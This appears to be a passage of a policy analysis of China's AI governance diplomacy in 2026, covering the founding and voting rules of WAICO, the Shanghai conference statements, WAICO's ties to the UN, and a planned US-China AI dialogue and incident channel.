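China has been building forums of its own without leaving the summits. In February 2026 it signed the New Delhi declaration. In July it and 28 other countries signed the agreement founding WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. In September China agreed to hold a separate dialogue on AI with the United States. WAICO mainly aims to give developing countries access to AI. Few of the countries that build the most capable models belong to it, so Beijing still needs other places to discuss severe risk with them.

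### From principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The version that China (2025) later submitted to a UN panel on science and technology describes AI as a source of great opportunities and of risks that are hard to foresee, and calls on countries to give development and security equal weight. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two other principles, respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a global public good under the UN framework.

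At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the body that became WAICO, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. One point covered safety, including risk assessment and sharing information on threats. Most of the others covered innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries.

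Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement in Beijing two weeks after the ceremony in Shanghai, and by November there were 38 signatories. But Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement enters into force only after three countries have ratified it. China was the first, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of both Russia's own decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it is unclear whether a third country had ratified by then.

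WAICO's members have already started meeting. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a meeting in Beijing as WAICO's first summit. Iran's delegates there asked for a department on AI ethics and affordable access to models and computing power. They also complained about American and Israeli military use of AI, although the agreement limits WAICO to civilian matters.

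### What the founding texts contain on severe risk

Only one of the four purposes in WAICO's agreement concerns risk. In Magliveras's summary, members will "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The other three are developing AI for everyone, widening cooperation and closing the gap in access between rich and poor countries. None of the organisation's six listed functions is about testing models or responding to accidents.

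China put more about risk into the Chair's Statement it issued at the July 2026 conference. The full text is in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Four of the statement's 15 points concern security and control, and the rest mostly cover industry, data, energy, jobs, trade and access. The table compares the statement with the agreement as Magliveras describes it.

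| Subject | WAICO agreement | Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Not among the purposes or functions | AI should always remain under it |
| Frontier models | Not singled out | Leading companies should develop them prudently and add guardrails |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Not singled out | A potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport |
| Terrorists and organised crime | Not singled out | Joint prevention, with emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" |
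| Biological or chemical weapons | Not singled out | Not mentioned |
| Testing and thresholds | No listed function | Monitoring and risk warning, but no thresholds |
| Access and training | A platform to match supply with demand, training, open-source development | The same themes, with a larger role for poorer countries in trade and supply chains |
| Standards | Members align rules and technical standards | Countries recognise one another's standards |

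The Chair's Statement is stronger on severe risk than the statement China signed in Paris, which didn't mention loss of control or attacks on infrastructure. This counts against the idea that Beijing raises these dangers only when a Western host puts them on the agenda. However, a chair's statement is the host's summary of a meeting, so China did not have to persuade anyone to sign it, and nobody took on an obligation.

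Xi gave the opening speech himself, for the first time in the conference's history. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, though the published summary gives no examples.

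Western specialists who attended disagree about how much this meant. In Graylin and colleagues' report on the conference, Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that he could have written the passage himself. Kristy Loke, another contributor, thinks the two kinds of risk Xi mentioned overlap with Western worries about models escaping control and people misusing them. Alvin Wang Graylin was more sceptical. His contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as information control, and he found loss of control "largely absent" from the priorities of Chinese laboratories.

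Graylin has the better evidence about priorities because he asked people what they work on. Little in Xi's passage was new. Wu Zhaohui had asked for human control at Bletchley, and the list of monitoring, warning and emergency response goes back to the Politburo's study session in April 2025. But the speaker was new, which matters because Chinese officials look to the top leader's words for permission. A Chinese scientist seeking money for research on loss of control can now quote Xi in support.

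Xi was far more specific about what China would provide. Over five years, it will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. It will also set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The training offer comes to about 1,000 places a year for more than 100 developing countries, which is useful but small. The weather pledge is hard to judge because agencies in more than 40 countries had already used the system online, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, a Global Times article (Ma and Zhang, 2026). Xi may have meant fuller versions of it.

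### China in New Delhi

Five months before Xi's speech, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech in New Delhi and promised help for the Global South, so China was promoting its own track within the summit series.

The declaration China endorsed fit that message well. Free Press Journal (2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which start with "democratizing AI resources" and include economic growth, science, skills and access. One of the seven is secure and trusted AI. In the preamble, the participants write that AI's promise "is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

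The head of the American delegation told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The summit text can hardly have required much of either government, since both he and Chen could accept it in the same week.

It is unclear whether CnAISDA took part in the New Delhi summit. The scholar who submitted recommendations on the final documents works at Tsinghua, a CnAISDA member, but that doesn't show the association itself took part. Its absence would be a notable change for a body meant to represent China abroad. China's plans for the next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027, are also unclear.

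China was represented by a more senior figure in Shanghai than in New Delhi, which suggests that Beijing gives the Shanghai conference priority. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Xi could open a conference in China without travelling abroad. A fairer comparison is with earlier editions of the Shanghai conference. Li, the premier, spoke there in 2025, and Xi took his place in 2026, when there was an organisation to launch.

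### What is WAICO for?

Some Western analysts think China built WAICO as an alternative to existing institutions. SESEC sees it as the result of years of work to shape "an alternative governance architecture, rather than accepting existing rules". *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU country has joined. The members include Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. A draft US letter telling countries to choose a camp suggests that Washington also saw WAICO as a rival.

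However, the membership is too mixed to form a disciplined bloc. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration. The agreement sets no political test for membership. Magliveras reports that any state may apply and that the Council, made up of the members, approves applications. SESEC notes that the Council may also admit observers, including governments that do not want to join.

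The voting rules do not guarantee China control either. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes in favour would be enough if all 26 voted. Nothing in the rules Magliveras describes gives China a veto. He worries more about the early period, when three ratifications would be enough to start work and one vote might carry a decision. With two members present, that could happen only if one abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both.

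China is more likely to gain influence by hosting the secretariat, supplying the models and paying for programmes than by outvoting other members. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves. SESEC is concerned that members with little technology of their own could adopt Chinese standards in practice, whatever the agreement provides. For example, a ministry in Laos that trains its staff on Chinese models and runs those models on Chinese equipment would have reason to prefer Chinese technical rules.

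George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told AP that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates AI supply chains among allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. But WAICO is unlikely to have begun as a response to Pax Silica, because Li proposed it in July 2025 and the United States launched Pax Silica late that year. Pax Silica also focuses on chips and the materials and factories behind them, while WAICO's agreement covers access, skills and standards.

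Chen's comparison is better at explaining the timing and the sales pitch. American restrictions gave Xi an easy contrast when he said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. But Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of its own most advanced models. If it adopts them, WAICO's members may get only the second-best Chinese models.

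The evidence for a bid to lead the developing world is much stronger. Xi called WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South", and nearly all its members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Semafor describes Chinese officials and executives pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere in a side room at a UN conference. It calls the strategy "token diplomacy", after the small units of text that AI models process. Caixin Global (2026) reports that at WAIC, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional WAICO office.

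This success has limits. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of the BRICS group of emerging economies, but three BRICS members, India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, are missing from SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members. India hosted its own AI summit for developing countries in February and has joined Pax Silica. Thailand is also missing from the list, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

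WAICO looks unlikely for now to become a second venue for the summits' work on severe risk, because of who belongs to it. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya are on SESEC's list. China is the only leading developer of frontier models among them, so an agreement inside WAICO on when to hold back a dangerous model would bind no American company. WAICO could do as much as the summits have on capacity-building, which the later summits also took up, and perhaps more, since it will have a budget and staff.

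Graylin thinks the view that WAICO competes with other institutions "is right about intent" and the view that it complements them is right "about substance". He recommends that Western governments engage with it, for example as observers or in technical work on testing standards. Several people he met in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. WAICO's power to align technical standards would give its members a legal basis for contributing to such a standard, but they have not yet shown that they want to.

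### Is WAICO outside the UN system?

Caixin Global describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) repeats the description. That arrangement seems to conflict with China's long-standing position that the UN should lead on AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun restated that position in September, two months after the signing.

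Caixin Global is right as a matter of law. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", and it answers to its own members, not to the General Assembly. But its founders have tied it to the UN. They undertook to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of WAICO's functions is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He is unlikely to have done so if he thought it was meant to replace the UN's work.

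WAICO's agenda also resembles what governments have been asking the UN for. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Graylin reports that it drew more than 1,500 submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity-building. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* includes gaps in access, skills and computing power among the recurring themes. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

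Magliveras argues that China needed a separate organisation because the UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and nobody there is discussing a treaty. He thinks WAICO's Council could adopt binding principles that later shape the UN's work. He also cites Basu's suggestion that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. If 38 governments arrive at the UN having already agreed on standards and wording, they will have an advantage over governments that have not.

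China's preference for the UN is consistent with its creation of WAICO if it values the UN for its many developing countries with equal votes. The two are harder to reconcile if Beijing believes on principle that the UN should do the work itself. The influence reading explains this combination better than the other two readings. China has also kept using forums it does not control, and in July it hosted an AI meeting for the Asia-Pacific group APEC, which includes the United States.

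### The dialogue with Washington

China's most important new forum on severe risk may be its dialogue with the United States. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, AP reported. When Xi visited the United States in September, they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

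The governments gave the dialogue different names. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), though Beijing also said it valued the American use of the other term. The American name suggests talks about the most powerful future systems. The Chinese name could also cover chips, trade and development, which Beijing would want to raise. But "super intelligence" was Trump's favoured phrase that month, so the disagreement may be partly about branding.

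It remains unclear whether the AI dialogue due by November took place. Prensa Latina's *China, US hold first Trade Council meeting* reports that a separate US-China Trade Council met by video on 13 November to discuss tariffs and farm goods. That meeting shows that the two governments were carrying out other parts of the summit agreement.

An incident channel is a modest idea, and it has a good precedent in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop encounters between their navies from turning into fights. Writing before the September summit, Graylin pointed out that both sides expected to remain adversaries. He reports a proposal from a session in Shanghai for something similar on AI, with a common list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. The United States and China would not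 need shared rules or much trust, but they would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and a Chinese official might want to include politically harmful content that an American would not.

Graylin also thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with Chinese officials. He thinks they would be more open to working against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

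China's willingness to hold bilateral talks with the United States is some of the better recent evidence for the engagement reading. If China wanted only to be heard and to have a vote, it could have stayed with WAICO and the UN, where many countries support it. On AI incidents, it needs to work with the United States, because American and Chinese companies are the most likely to cause one. The influence reading can also explain China's willingness to talk, since bilateral talks treat it as America's equal. The details of any meeting would help to decide between the two readings, especially whether China sent people who understand model testing and whether it told the Americans anything about its own laboratories.

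### Beijing's reply to calls for a slower pace

In the same month, leading figures in the American AI industry were calling for slower development. When a reporter asked Guo about their warnings on 15 September, he replied that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released the day before, and added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own". Trump had just dismissed the same warnings as a "global warming scam", so Beijing sounded more worried than Washington, at least in public statements.

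China also gave a harsher response, calling the American warnings "fear marketing", according to the headline on NDTV's account of a New York Times report. Guo's reply, as PTI reports it, contains nothing similar. The phrase may have come from other officials or from commentators, so it is weaker evidence of government policy than Guo's statement.

The two responses are compatible, because a government can believe that AI might escape human control and also suspect American companies of exaggerating the danger to sell their products or hold back competitors. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. A related headline on the site that carried PTI's report describes Beijing as hitting back at a call by Anthropic's chief executive "to curb China's AI development". If Chinese officials saw the appeal for a slower pace as a plan to keep China behind, they could reject it and still believe the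 risk was real.

On the engagement reading, Guo's warning reflects a concern that has reached the foreign ministry, and the dismissal is aimed at the people raising it. But he made no counter-offer, which weakens this reading. A government that feared a loss of control but disliked American terms could have proposed its own, such as a joint limit on the most dangerous experiments. In his published remarks, Guo offered only general support for safeguards and global cooperation.

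On the presence reading, both statements are just talk. A spokesman can warn that AI could get out of control without committing to anything, and dismissing calls for restraint leaves Chinese laboratories free to continue. This reading fits the absence of any announced slowdown in China. It fits less well with the September agreement on an incident channel, unless the channel turns out to exist only in the two governments' statements.

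On the influence reading, China uses the warning to support its claim that everyone needs a say in AI, and the dismissal to deny American companies the right to set the agenda. This reading fits the wording best, because Guo went straight from the danger to the UN and "true multilateralism". But it also leaves a puzzle, because a government interested only in catching up should have welcomed American calls for American restraint. A pause in California would have given Chinese developers time to close the gap. Dismissing those calls makes more sense if Beijing expected that it would have to slow down too.
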